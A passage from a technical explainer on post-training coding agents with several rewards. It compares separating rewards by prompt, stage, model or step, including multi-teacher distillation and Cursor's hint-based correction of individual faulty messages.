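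Storing that many numbers for long rollouts and more than ten teachers would be impractical. DeepSeek instead saves each teacher's last internal state and recomputes the probabilities when needed. In the smaller V4 model, that state has 4,096 numbers, about a thirtieth as many. The teachers' weights stay in shared storage, and the system sorts the training examples by teacher so that a processor holds only one teacher's output layer in memory at a time. The Solar report calls the method trivial to write down but expensive to serve.

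For coding agents, the student also needs live environments in which to make its own attempts. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) describes an alternative that takes fewer resources, which is to train the student on recorded attempts by the teachers. The student then trains only on situations that the teachers got into. If it makes a mistake that a teacher would never make, the recordings contain no example of how to recover.

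Cognition trained SWE-2's effort levels in a single run, so it had no separate models to merge. SWE-2's gains over Kimi K3 show that a single run can improve a merged model, but they don't show that it would have matched nine specialists trained from the same starting point.

### A hint at the faulty step

Even when rewards are separated by prompt, stage and model, the final score of a long rollout doesn't identify which step was responsible for it. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 with a method that corrects individual messages. In Cursor's example, the policy calls a tool that doesn't exist in the current session, gets the error "Tool not found", and then makes many valid calls.

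Suppose a rollout has 300 tool calls, one of them broken, and passes its tests. Training then usually reinforces the broken call along with the rest. Comparing many rollouts should show that the call does slight harm. If it lowers the pass rate from 50% to 49%, though, a developer would need about 20,000 rollouts with the mistake and 20,000 without it for the difference to reach twice its standard error.

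Reflection's work on predicting the results of training supports this argument. It models a behaviour's growth with a formula from population genetics:

rate of change in the behaviour's log-odds ≈ constant × g × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the share of rollouts that contain the behaviour, and g is its effect on the reward, measured in standard deviations within a group. A behaviour with g near zero stays about as common as fine-tuning left it. In the example, g is −0.01 / 0.5 = −0.02, so training would remove the broken call a fiftieth as fast as an equally common mistake that lowers the reward by a full standard deviation. A related formula predicted the gains in Reflection's rewards across 318 runs fairly well, with a correlation of 0.79.

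A penalty for broken calls would make g larger, but it would still lower the advantage of the whole rollout, including the valid calls. Cursor's method works on the faulty turn alone:

1. Cursor inserts a short hint just before the faulty message, such as a reminder that lists the available tools.
2. The model computes its token probabilities again with the hint in view. This hinted version is the teacher.
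3. The same model without the hint is the student. A KL loss moves its probabilities towards the teacher's, for that turn only.
4. The usual reinforcement learning on the whole rollout continues alongside.

In an invented example, the student gives the missing tool a probability of 0.30 and a suitable one 0.50. With the hint, these become 0.01 and 0.85. Training then lowers the first probability and raises the second at the point where the mistake occurred. The student's input never includes the hint, so it learns to avoid the mistake without a reminder.

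Z.ai uses a simpler step-by-step method in fine-tuning. It keeps mistakes in its example rollouts so the model can learn how to recover from them, but leaves the mistaken tokens out of the loss. This avoids teaching the mistakes but, unlike the hint, doesn't show the model what to do instead.

The method suits preferences particularly well because a confusing explanation or a break with the project's style usually occurs in one specific place. Cursor applied it to coding style and communication. The calendar agent's message "Fixed" could get the hint "Explain the cause and list the tests you ran", while the code written before it would keep its test reward.

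A person or program has to find the faulty message and write a good hint. If the hint is wrong, the model efficiently learns the wrong behaviour. The teacher is the same model with more information, so a hint can bring out only what the model can already do. For example, "Find the race condition" won't help a model that can't recognise one. The KL loss is used alongside the main reward, so the developer still has to choose how heavily to weight it. Cursor hasn't published that weight, how it selects messages, or results from a run without the hints.

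### Comparing the four methods

| Separation | What it prevents | Main cost | Most relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| By prompt | Rewards on different scales competing within a group | Coding tasks get no preference signal, and habits spread between prompts | *GLM-5*: gains in four domains, all scored for correctness |
| By stage | Rewards competing at the same time | Forgetting, and often a repair stage | *Beam Model Technical Report*: steady scores when training narrowed to one area |
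| By model | One kind of training damaging another before the merge | Several full training runs, plus running the teachers | *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*: close to the best coding teacher, worse at creative writing |
| By step | Blame or credit for one message spreading over the whole rollout | Finding faults and writing hints | Cursor's description, without figures |

None of this evidence comes from a controlled comparison with a summed reward. Xiaomi compares its merge with older training methods, but on competition mathematics and contest programming, where preferences hardly matter. A proper test would train the same starting model with a weighted sum and with each alternative, using the same coding tasks, tests, style judge and amount of computing power. Maintainers could then review the resulting code.

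The choice may also matter less than the work that goes into the tasks. For *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek kept to fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation, which it now calls the standard recipe, and credited essentially all of its gains to better data and environments. DeepSeek didn't vary the recipe, so this doesn't show that it is the best one.

The user with the calendar bug needs a correct fix and a good explanation of it. For this case, the methods differ most in whether both rewards ever apply to the same piece of work. Separating the rewards by prompt keeps them completely apart, as does a merge that sends all coding tasks to a specialist trained on tests. A later preference stage can affect the code if it includes coding prompts. Reflection's random choice of teacher and Cursor's hints can both teach a model to write a correct fix and explain it well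 in the same rollout.
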